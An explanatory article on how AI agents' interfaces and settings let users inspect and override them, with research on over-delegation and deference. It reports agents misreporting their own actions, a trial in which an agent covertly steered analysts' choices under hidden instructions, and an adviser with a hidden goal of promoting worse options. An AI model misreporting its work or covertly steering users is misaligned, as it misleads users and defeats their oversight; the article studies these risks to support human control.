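# Interface and configuration choices that let users inspect and override AI assistants

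## What happens between a request and a result

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer system that answers requests in ordinary language or carries out tasks for its users. Early versions of both returned text, and the user decided what to do with it. Current versions also search the web, read the user's email, fill in forms and buy things. An assistant that takes actions like these over several steps is usually called an agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where the user delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

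Users who hand over a task also hand over the small decisions inside it, and they often accept the result without looking at those decisions. This is sometimes sensible, but it is over-delegation when a check would have been worth the effort. How easily users can check and correct the work depends a good deal on the interface (what the assistant shows and which buttons it offers) and the configuration (settings fixed in advance, such as which accounts the assistant may read and whether it may spend money without asking).

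### The parts

In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents*, an agent has three core components: a model, tools and instructions. On its own, the model can only take in text and produce more text. It can explain how to compare insurance policies, for example, but cannot fetch a quote without tools.

A tool is a program that the model can call on, such as a web search, a calculator, a connected email account or a browser that fills in forms. To use one, the model writes a short message in a set format, naming the tool and what it should do. Ordinary software around the model reads the message, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input as text. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its programming agent, calls this software the harness. Designers can put most of the controls in the harness because it receives every tool call before the tool runs, and can log the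 call, block it, or hold it until the user agrees.

Instructions are text that tells the model what to do and how to behave. The user's request is one instruction. Others come from the companies behind the product, and the user often cannot see them.

An assistant also needs sources, meaning anything it draws information from, such as its training, web pages, files, email, notes saved from earlier conversations, and the user's own words. Claude Code, for instance, starts each session by loading up to 200 lines of notes that it saved in earlier sessions, including the user's preferences. Whatever the assistant reads has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. When the window fills up, Claude Code replaces the older conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. ChatGPT also truncates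 long conversations. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. An assistant may therefore no longer have a request that the user stated clearly an hour earlier.

### The loop

These parts run in a loop, which Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* sets out for programmers roughly as follows:

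1. The model receives the request, together with its instructions, a list of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. It produces text, or one or more tool calls, or both.
3. The harness runs the tools and returns the results to the model.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model produces a reply with no tool call in it. That reply is the result.

Anthropic gives the example of a request to fix failing tests in a program. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It opens two files, edits one, and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model reports this in one sentence. A bigger job can take dozens of tool calls, each depending on the result of the last.

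The loop ends when the model stops calling tools. Nothing in the loop itself compares the result with what the user wanted. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the assistant hands back "something it believes works". Programmers who build on Anthropic's software can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but neither cap applies unless they set it.

The loop also continues after a refusal. If a user or a rule blocks a tool call, the block applies only to that call, and the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

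### A household renews its insurance

Take an invented household whose home insurance runs out at the end of the month. One of its members types: "Please renew our home insurance and find us a good price." The assistant has access to the family's email, to a set of saved preferences and to a stored payment card. (This is not far from what products already offer. The tasks listed in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* include contacting businesses for quotes through public forms and tracking a parcel with details from a connected email account.) The run goes like this:

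1. The assistant searches the email account and finds the current insurer's renewal offer: $1,260 for the year, with cover for water damage and a $500 deductible, the part of any claim that the household pays itself.
2. It reads the saved preferences. One says "prefers the cheapest option". The assistant saved it months ago, when somebody was booking a flight.
3. It visits four other insurers and fills in their quote forms. The forms ask for the age of the roof, and it takes a figure from an old email. The household has replaced the roof since. One insurer wants a phone call, so the assistant drops it.
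4. It compares the offers. One, at $1,090, matches the present cover. The cheapest costs $980, has a $1,500 deductible and leaves out water damage.
5. It picks the cheapest.
6. It pays, and reports that the home has insurance for another year at a saving of $280.

Nothing in that last message is false, but the household asked to "renew" and now has a new insurer and a policy that covers less and is based on a wrong answer about the roof. The six steps cover all four stages of a task that a user can hand over: gathering information (steps 1 to 3), analysing it, choosing, and acting.

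If the product allowed it, the household could have inspected what the assistant was doing and stepped in at almost every point.

| Moment | What the household could look at | How it could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Which accounts the assistant may read; whether it may pay | Disconnect the email account; set a spending limit |
| Reading email and preferences | Which messages and saved notes it used | Delete the note about cheap options |
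| Collecting quotes | Sites visited; answers entered in the forms | Correct the roof's age; add an insurer |
| Comparing and picking | The offers side by side; the reason for the pick | Change the criteria; choose another offer |
| Paying | Recipient, amount, what the money buys | Refuse; take over and finish by hand |
| Afterwards | The final message; the policy document | Cancel, on the insurer's terms |

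Most of the middle column would come from a trace, the record of steps, reasons and evidence that an assistant shows its user. Some traces contain more than others. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a plain text file on the user's computer. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of some models and shows a summary at most, partly because that reasoning may contain content that breaks OpenAI's rules and partly for competitive reasons. The assistant's closing message is a poor substitute for a trace. Mittal and colleagues sorted 6,623 Reddit complaints about agents and found that about a tenth concerned agents that had misreported their own actions, for example by listing a file as updated when it was not.

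The best-known control on the right-hand side of the table is the permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the assistant carries it out. OpenAI says that it designed ChatGPT's browser to ask before actions that are hard to undo or that create a financial or legal commitment, and it tells users to check the recipient, item, price and proposed action before they agree. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, users can also interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop the task at any point. Only some actions can be undone. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can go back, but snapshots don't cover actions that take effect on somebody else's computer, such as a payment to an insurer.

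### Inspecting and overriding

The two right-hand columns of the table cover inspecting and overriding. Inspecting means finding out what the assistant did and why, while overriding means refusing, stopping, altering or reversing an action.

If the household had a perfect trace but no way to intervene, it could read an hour after the payment that the new policy leaves out water damage. It could follow the reasoning back to a note about a flight, but it would still have the wrong policy.

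Now suppose the household gets a prompt before the payment that shows only the insurer's name, the sum of $980 and two buttons. It would be right to refuse, but it sees no reason to, because the price looks good and the screen doesn't mention water damage. If it refuses anyway, out of unease, it gains very little, because the model hasn't been told what was wrong and may well come back with the next-cheapest policy that has the same gap.

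Inspection and override work when the user can do both at the same moment, early enough to change the result. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks an assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant asks the user to confirm a short list: the dates, an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf for three nights, a total budget of $4,000, and a 24-hour deadline for finishing everything. The user can see the assumption about flights and reject it in the same reply. If the household had received a similar list ("I will switch insurer if that is cheaper, and I will put price ahead of cover"), they would probably have objected within seconds. The list would not have mentioned the roof, which came up only once the forms were open.

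The designer decides how much of each power a user gets, and that decision need not depend on how good the model is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to work without the user, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan directly and take over any part of the work. A consultant can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over. The same model could renew the insurance under any of these arrangements, and even a very strong model has little autonomy, on this definition, if it must consult its user before each action.

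### Who configures the assistant

Three parties settle what the household can see and change.

The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and so sets its usual behaviour, including when it tends to ask the user before acting and when it goes ahead. The deployer is the organisation, such as a bank, an employer or an insurance comparison site, that puts the model into a product and writes instructions for it. Anthropic calls this party the operator, while OpenAI calls it the developer. The user makes the requests and adjusts whatever settings remain. One company can have two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it runs ChatGPT on its own models.

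When instructions conflict, the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the Spec as updated in August 2026. Text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page or an email, has no authority by default, even if it is phrased as an order. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop instructs its assistant not to bring up competitors and to steer customers back to the shop's own goods, and OpenAI counts an assistant that complies as behaving correctly. Similarly, if the household renewed its policy through an insurer's own assistant, it might get a comparison of only that insurer's policies. The household could not override the instruction that caused this, and might never learn that the instruction existed.

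The deployer can also take over the user's controls. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists choices that a user may see, including "Always ask" and a setting that lets ChatGPT read from a connected app without asking. People who use ChatGPT through an employer may instead see prompts that follow the employer's policy.

### Why a capable assistant still needs checking

Some of the mistakes models make cost money. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31 on a dozen eggs for the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler. OpenAI's Model Spec distinguishes misunderstanding a task (a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files) from understanding it but making an error while carrying it out. The mistake about the roof's age was an error of execution, while dropping the water cover was closer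 to a misunderstanding. Training does not reliably remove either kind, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully behave as it intends.

Better models should make fewer mistakes, but they still won't know what nobody has told them, and a request rarely states everything its author wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, distinguishes a person's immediate desire from the final goal behind it and from background standards that the person might not mention even when asked about their goals. Somebody who wants a bug fixed presumably wants the program to stay in the same programming language, but probably wouldn't think to say so. The household's immediate desire is a renewed policy at a good price, and its final goal is to be able to pay for repairs after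 a burst pipe. It may also have a background standard of never again dealing with a certain insurer that once treated it badly over the phone. No email records that call, so even a very capable assistant could not learn about it from the household's email.

A capable assistant can notice such a gap and ask about it. Asking helps but takes up the user's time, and Askell and Carlsmith list needless questions on simple tasks as one of the things that make an assistant annoying. Users can also narrow the gap themselves by avoiding open-ended requests like "Check my email and handle everything," which OpenAI advises against.

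Users cannot count on noticing when an assistant has filled a gap badly. Mittal and colleagues sorted the Reddit complaints into 23 kinds of failure and had 73 experienced users of agents rate written scenarios of them. The kinds rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing (−1 would be a perfect inverse match). These are opinions about short scenarios, and the complaints came largely from programmers, so the result is little evidence of how often people miss such failures in practice. Constant watching is not an obvious remedy. One Reddit user, paraphrased in the study, did "babysit" most of an agent's actions and found that the work took several times longer than doing it alone.

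## What over-delegation is and how it is measured

Users can't check everything an assistant does and still save time, so they have to leave some of its work unchecked. Over-delegation means leaving work or a decision to an assistant, unchecked, when checking it or deciding oneself would have been worth the effort. This depends on how much the user stood to lose and how much effort a check would have taken at the time, not on how things turned out. If the household in the insurance example could have read the list of what its new policy covers in two minutes and didn't, it over-delegated even if no pipe ever bursts.

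### When a check pays

Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the result contains an error, d is the chance that a check finds the error and fixes it, L is the loss that the error would cause, and c is the cost of checking, mostly the user's time. This is ordinary expected-value arithmetic. Multiplying p by d gives the chance that there is an error and the check removes it, and multiplying by L turns that into the average saving per check.

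Suppose an assistant books flights for a traveller. One booking in twenty (p = 0.05) has a serious mistake, such as the wrong date on a non-refundable ticket, that costs £400 (L). Checking a booking takes about £5 worth of the traveller's time. Without checks, the traveller loses an average of £20 per booking. Checking is worthwhile if it catches half of the mistakes (d = 0.5), which saves £10 per booking on average, but not if it catches only a fifth (d = 0.2), which saves £4. The break-even point is d = 0.25.

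The same traveller, taking the same care, could be in either position, because d depends so much on the screen. If the assistant shows only the airline, the price and two buttons, even an attentive person is unlikely to spot a wrong date. If it shows the ticket date next to the date in the original request, most people would see the mismatch. The interface also affects c, since one line takes less time to read than forty pages of trace.

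A poor interface can therefore make it rational not to check. A traveller who clicks straight through the uninformative screen has not over-delegated, by the definition above, because the check wasn't worth £5. But the traveller still loses an average of £20 per booking, which the designer could have cut by half or more. So when users accept nearly everything without reading it, the interface may be at fault.

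A check can also spoil a correct result. If the user wrongly changes a correct booking with probability f, and the change costs as much as an ordinary mistake, the expected loss from checking is (1 − p) × f × L. With f at 2%, that comes to £7.60 per booking, which reduces the value of the check from £10 to £2.40, too little to justify making it. When the loss from a mistake falls on someone else, such as an analyst's client, a user who counts only their own losses will check less than that person would want.

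Users also have to guess p from experience that may not apply. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The assistant had a different fixed accuracy on each task. Participants partly carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but about half as fast as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, prescribes. These estimates were the main factor in whether they accepted the assistant's answers. Someone who has used an assistant to correct grammar for a month may therefore trust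 its travel plans more than they should.

### Neighbouring ideas

Overreliance is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong. It overlaps with over-delegation, but each can occur without the other. Someone who asks an assistant whether a café is open, walks there and finds it shut has overrelied, but few people would think the answer was worth checking by phone first. A traveller who skips a worthwhile check but happens to get the right ticket has over-delegated without accepting anything wrong. A user who checks a result properly and still misses the mistake has overrelied under this definition, but it seems unfair to call that over-delegation.

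Automation bias is a tendency to give a machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence. It can affect people who haven't handed over any of the work. An article in The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers interpreted cases with and without software that detects possible cancers. The six most skilled readers got significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the software. They were still reading the images themselves, so telling them to delegate less would have made little sense.

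A complacent user watches less closely because the assistant has been reliable so far. Complacency is hard to distinguish from good judgment, because a long run of correct results is a real reason to lower p. A user whose assistant has filed 99 expense claims correctly may be right to leave the hundredth unread, unless it is the first one in a foreign currency. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a similar pattern within a short session. In the study, 56 engineering students each watched seven videos, saw an AI's answer to a question about each one, and said how much of a similar task they would hand over. The odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by 22% with each further video, even at the same level of trust. The experiment could not separate learning from fatigue or habit.

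Deference is adopting the assistant's preference on a question, whether or not the question has one right answer. If the insurance assistant had asked the household whether to prioritize price or cover and recommended price, and the household had agreed, nobody could mark that answer as an error. Agreeing would still be over-delegation if a minute's thought would have led the household to a choice that clearly suited it better.

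Finally, some delegation is justified even when it looks careless. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment with professional radiologists and an AI tool that did better than two-thirds of them, according to The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025). Access to the tool's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, and they frequently overrode it when it was confident. According to the paper, they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the scans. Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either a human or the AI, and rarely to a human with AI help. A hospital that let the tool read some scans alone would look negligent, but on this evidence it might get better diagnoses if someone knew which scans to give the tool.

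### Ways of measuring it

Measuring over-delegation directly requires p, d, L and c for the same user and task. None of the experiments described here has all four, so each measures a related quantity instead.

The easiest method is to ask people whether they would delegate. After each video, Chiatti and colleagues had the students choose between rejecting the AI's help on a similar task, using it and verifying the output, and delegating fully. The students chose verification in 59% of the 392 trials, rejection in 29% and full delegation in 12%. Even in the 64 trials where they gave the AI the highest trust rating, they chose verification 37 times, so a trust rating is a poor substitute for a question about delegation. However, the students were only stating intentions about a future task and didn't have to spend any time verifying.

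A researcher can instead plant an error and see who corrects it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed the score to either a human or an AI, and recorded the experts' revised marks. Such experiments measure overreliance and come closest to measuring d. Researchers have used the same approach to measure how often people catch dangerous commands.

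Planting an error in the assistant's advice only works when the task has a right answer. For other tasks, a researcher can randomize what the assistant recommends and see whether people's choices follow.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Experts who hand work to an agent usually assume that they still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of that assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect.

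Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code on data from an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service for farms, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth keeping. The board had not said what it meant by productivity, so participants had to choose a definition and settle three other questions that also had no single correct answer.

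| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | How farms changed after joining, set against change elsewhere | Levels of productivity, adjusted for differences between farms |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled in the service | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts the same | Bigger producers count for more |

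A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour in each of these decisions and in the final recommendation. The agent received these preferences in hidden instructions. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the instructions also told the agent to stay honest, falsify nothing and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant suspected that anyone had set the agent's views in advance.

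On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%, because a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, regardless of what the analyst preferred. Herdagdelen and colleagues also express the effect as a difference of 72 percentage points between the share of analysts who picked a given option when the agent favoured it (about 86%) and the share who picked it when the agent favoured the alternative (about 14%).

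Many of the analysts probably had no opinion to give up. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But the agent also swayed analysts who had already taken a position. When it disagreed with them, 60% switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

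The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069, where p is the p-value, not the chance of error in the checking rule). It also had no significant effect on whether people recommended a policy that contradicted their own estimate. These results offer limited reassurance, because the earlier decisions largely determined the estimate. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the four analytical leans alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common answer. They describe that analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating.

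Participants could later usually identify the options they had chosen, and 52% felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager who read only the justifications would have had little chance of detecting the agent's influence. Participants weren't necessarily fooling themselves, since someone convinced by an argument may reasonably use it without naming its source. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

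These results come from a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report, says that neither research experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, though a study of 50 people could easily miss a modest difference. The agent also had instructions to take a side. Without them it still chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so ordinary agents also favor particular options, but they may not argue for them as persistently.

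Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register a plan in advance so that they cannot pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result, and registering late gives weaker protection. That kind of picking seems unlikely to produce a gap of 72 points, but the smaller effects deserve more caution.

The agent seems to have helped its users a lot in other ways. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses by people who worked without it had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. But this comparison was not randomised. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), another Chinese press report, the comparison group was 11 people who had chosen not to use AI, so the 55% represents six people.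 They may have differed from the rest in skill, habits or patience. An improvement this large is plausible, but the trial used randomisation only to test the effect of the agent's leans.

### Is it a mistake to follow a good adviser?

An analyst might reply that nobody in this trial did anything wrong, because both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly for its choice. When neither option is clearly better, following a competent colleague saves effort and does no harm. Under the checking rule, if neither option can be an error, then p is zero and no check is worth the effort.

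This seems right for a single analyst when neither they nor their client has a view, but it is less convincing once the client has a purpose. 新智元 reports that each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, while the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%, so two defensible analyses could lead to opposite advice. A cooperative whose members are short of cash probably cares more about yield per unit of cost than yield per hectare, but an analyst who never considers the alternative won't ask which measure it prefers. Turner (2026) makes a similar point in *AI advice and expert judgment* about analyses that look sound and have correct code but rest on judgement calls their author barely considered.

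Over-delegation is a larger worry when many analysts use the same model. Human analysts lean in different directions, so when ten teams study a question separately and agree, readers take the agreement as evidence. It is much weaker evidence if all ten teams use the same model and inherit its leans. Suppose that analysts left to themselves would split evenly on some decision. The chance that at least eight of ten teams end up on the same side is then about 11%. If each team independently follows a shared lean 86% of the time, the chance is about 85%. This calculation assumes that people follow a model's ordinary leans as readily as they followed the assigned ones, which the trial didn't test. According to IT之家, the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus and add that it could make reviews of AI safety less independent.

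How far this goes depends on how many people use the same agent. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (Alizadeh, 2026) compared two coding agents on a social science question that many human analysts had also studied. Under default instructions, one agent fitted about 55 statistical models per run and the other about 18, so teams that used different agents would at least not share all the same habits.

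The defence of the analysts also assumes that the adviser is good, and users may be unable to tell. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Each decision had one option that was best by design. Some participants consulted an AI adviser with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, which made their odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times higher. In the financial decisions, 87% of people still called the adviser with only the hidden goal helpful, compared with 79% for a version that also used known influence techniques and 97.5% for the neutral adviser. Following the bad advice was overreliance because a better option was available, but to participants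 it may have felt much like following good advice.

So the 86% measures deference, and only part of it can be over-delegation. The clearest candidates are decisions where the client's aims favoured one option or somebody was relying on the analyst for an independent opinion. Some designs try to prevent over-delegation in such decisions, for instance by showing the strongest argument for each option.

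### Finishing the work and understanding it

Over-delegation looks rather different on a task with real errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company think aloud while using a coding agent. Their task, which the company had used in hiring, was to build a prototype model that predicts which employees will leave.

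The brief pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent only the brief, it built the stand-in from the same variables it then used to make predictions. The resulting model was over 90% accurate, but the accuracy was meaningless because the model was predicting a label derived from its own inputs. Statisticians call this label leakage.

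Two researchers rated each session on a five-point scale, from an agent working on its own to full human involvement. The more involved people were, the less complete their work was (a rank correlation of −0.59) and the better they could explain it afterwards (+0.73). Participants who planned by pasting the brief into the agent finished 82% of the required work on average, compared with 18% for those who explored the data and broke the problem into parts. One designer got a complete result with only two prompts but couldn't answer any of the questions about how the model worked.

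The time limit accounts for some of this. Participants had 30 minutes for a task that job applicants had been given several days to do, so checking left them less time to finish. This made c in the rule very high.

Whether delegation made the work less valid is much less clear. According to the abstract, people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the differences in the results are small. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a gap that was not statistically significant. Experts in data science scored 59% and novices 50%. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 had label leakage, including four of the six experts, and none of the 11 noticed it.

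Some of these people did try to check the agent's work. One designer, who reported very little trust in AI, kept reading the output but admitted being unable to "really pick out issues". Another read much of it aloud line by line. Both scored 38% for validity. Two others had the agent check its own work or had agents criticise each other, but still missed the leak. For these participants d was close to zero, so by the rule even conscientious checks were barely worth making. To check better, they would have needed either more knowledge of statistics or an interface that showed which variables had gone into the stand-in.

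Participants still missed errors when Ma and colleagues asked them to review a flawed analysis without AI. About 70% noticed that the analysis had wrongly excluded people who didn't use a certain product, which the text stated openly. Nobody noticed that it treated a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, as a real negative relationship. To catch that, a reviewer had to compare the text with the number behind it.

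Experts scored 51% for understanding on average, against 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three handed everything to three subagents (agents that the main agent starts), looked at none of their intermediate reasoning, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Ma and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses for larger studies because their 20 participants all came from one company.

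Before the session, the researchers also asked people to rate how involved they usually are when working with an agent, on the same five-point scale the researchers used. Seven of the 12 novices rated themselves as more involved than they were in the session, and none rated themselves as less involved. The experts were about right on average. The question was about people's usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain part of the gap. Only four of the 20 people gave a different rating after the task.

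## How many stages of the work the assistant handles

An assistant can do more for its user in two ways. It can take over more stages of the task, for instance by choosing and buying an insurance policy as well as collecting quotes. It can also chain together more steps of its own, such as searches, form entries and calculations. Handling more stages doesn't always take more steps. An assistant may take fifty steps just to collect quotes, but only two to pay a bill on request.

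Both could lead to over-delegation. A household that leaves the choice to the assistant never has to compare the offers, so it may not know enough to spot a bad one. In the checking rule (a check is worthwhile when p × d × L > c), d falls, and c rises because the household would have to do the comparison from scratch. Extra steps mainly raise p, the chance that the result contains an error. A higher p makes checking more worthwhile, but users can't see p. If they check long jobs as rarely as they checked short ones, they may start to over-delegate.

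### The four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the stages to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. In the insurance renewal, gathering information means collecting the quotes, analysing means comparing them, choosing means picking a policy, and acting means paying.

Each stage depends on the one before. If the roof's age is wrong, the quotes will be wrong too, and choosing carefully among them won't correct them.

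A designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage. At the choosing stage, the assistant could list all the offers, recommend one, buy one unless the household objects by Friday, or buy one and report afterwards. It could do any of these whether it collected the quotes itself or the household typed them in.

Researchers call the overall amount the degree of automation. It goes up when a system takes on a later stage, covers more stages, or does more within a stage. This definition lets us rank some systems, but not all, and it doesn't give a number. For example, it doesn't settle whether an assistant that collects and compares quotes entirely alone is more automated than one that only suggests a policy from quotes the household collected and compared.

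*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) gives one reason why the later stages may be riskier to hand over. Help with gathering and analysing information can improve people's performance even when it is only about 70% reliable. But when a system proposes a decision or carries out an action, the user either accepts it or rejects it, so more depends on whether the user's trust matches the system's reliability.

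### Experiments on older kinds of automation

Well before language-model assistants existed, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, asked whether more automation leaves people worse off when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise their 2014 meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). In general, people did better with more automation while it worked and worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

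Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and correlated the ranks. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better results, and −1 with worse ones. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness, which means knowing what state the system and its automation are in. The evidence on awareness was mixed, with a loss in five of 11 experiments, no difference in four and a gain in two.

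The most useful finding for designers comes from six experiments that compared automation that stops at analysis with automation that also chooses. The correlations there were much stronger, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The suggested explanation is that people who choose for themselves keep track of the situation and can take over when the automation stops. If so, the household would lose fairly little by letting the assistant collect and compare quotes, and a good deal more by letting it pick one.

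The −0.90 is only suggestive, because the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the main results and not all six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants, but *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result for pilots. When a computer located and identified targets but the pilots controlled weapon release, they responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation.

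In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, which would explain why results from simple laboratory tasks might not carry over. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. also studied a complex control setting and found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation.

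Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment had not tested their claim. A valve in the plant failed, but the computer system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, and better guidance might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The measure of awareness covered which readings mattered at a given moment, but not their values. Each condition had only eight crews. The crews' own ratings of how far they were out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they regard the question as open.

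The objection about the valve seems right, and it matters for AI assistants. A household using a well-functioning assistant to deal with a burst pipe is much like the nuclear crews, while one whose assistant has bought the wrong insurance policy faces the situation the lumberjack effect describes. Most people renewing their insurance are also more like students in a laboratory than a licensed reactor crew, though this is less true of professionals who use an agent in their own field.

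The breakdowns in the meta-analysis were mostly obvious, because the automation stopped and people had to take over. A language-model assistant that makes a mistake usually carries on and reports success, a difference that neither side had reason to discuss. Its user first has to notice the mistake, and the figures for taking over after a breakdown are weak evidence of how well people do that.

### When the analysis already contains the choice

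The advice to let users make the final choice assumes that they can leave the analysis to the assistant without losing much control over the decision. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the analysts made the final recommendation, but the agent's leanings in the earlier analysis largely determined it. The insurance case has the same problem, because once the assistant has decided to compare policies by price alone, a household that picks the first one on the list has decided very little.

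Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) make a related argument in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* They think designers who want to support people's decisions often automate the analysis without meaning to. A typical tool shows a recommendation with an explanation, and the user works backwards to see whether the recommendation makes sense. Asking users for their own judgment first may get them more involved, but they still have to make sense of an analysis they took no part in. They support this argument with earlier research and did not run their own experiment.

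There is very little direct evidence on how the number of stages a language-model assistant handles affects its users. None of the language-model studies described here gave people the same task and varied only which stages the assistant handled. Researchers could easily run such an experiment. They could give four groups the same insurance renewal, in which the cheapest policy leaves out water damage. The first group would get the raw quotes, the second a comparison, the third a recommendation, and the fourth a purchase that needed only a final click. Comparing how many people in each group noticed the missing cover would show how handing over each further stage affects their chances of catching the problem.

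### The role left to the user

The stages describe which work the user hands over. The five roles proposed by Feng and colleagues describe how much control the user keeps while the assistant does it. Applied to the insurance renewal, the roles might look like this:

| Role | How the renewal goes | What the household can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The household plans the search; the assistant summarises a policy when asked | Direct everything |
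| Collaborator | The assistant drafts a plan, and they divide the work | Edit the plan; take over any part |
| Consultant | The assistant plans and searches, and asks what the household wants from a policy | Answer, comment, pause, ask for changes |
| Approver | The assistant picks a policy and asks for permission to pay | Approve or refuse; supply a password |
| Observer | The assistant picks and pays | Read the log; use an emergency off-switch |

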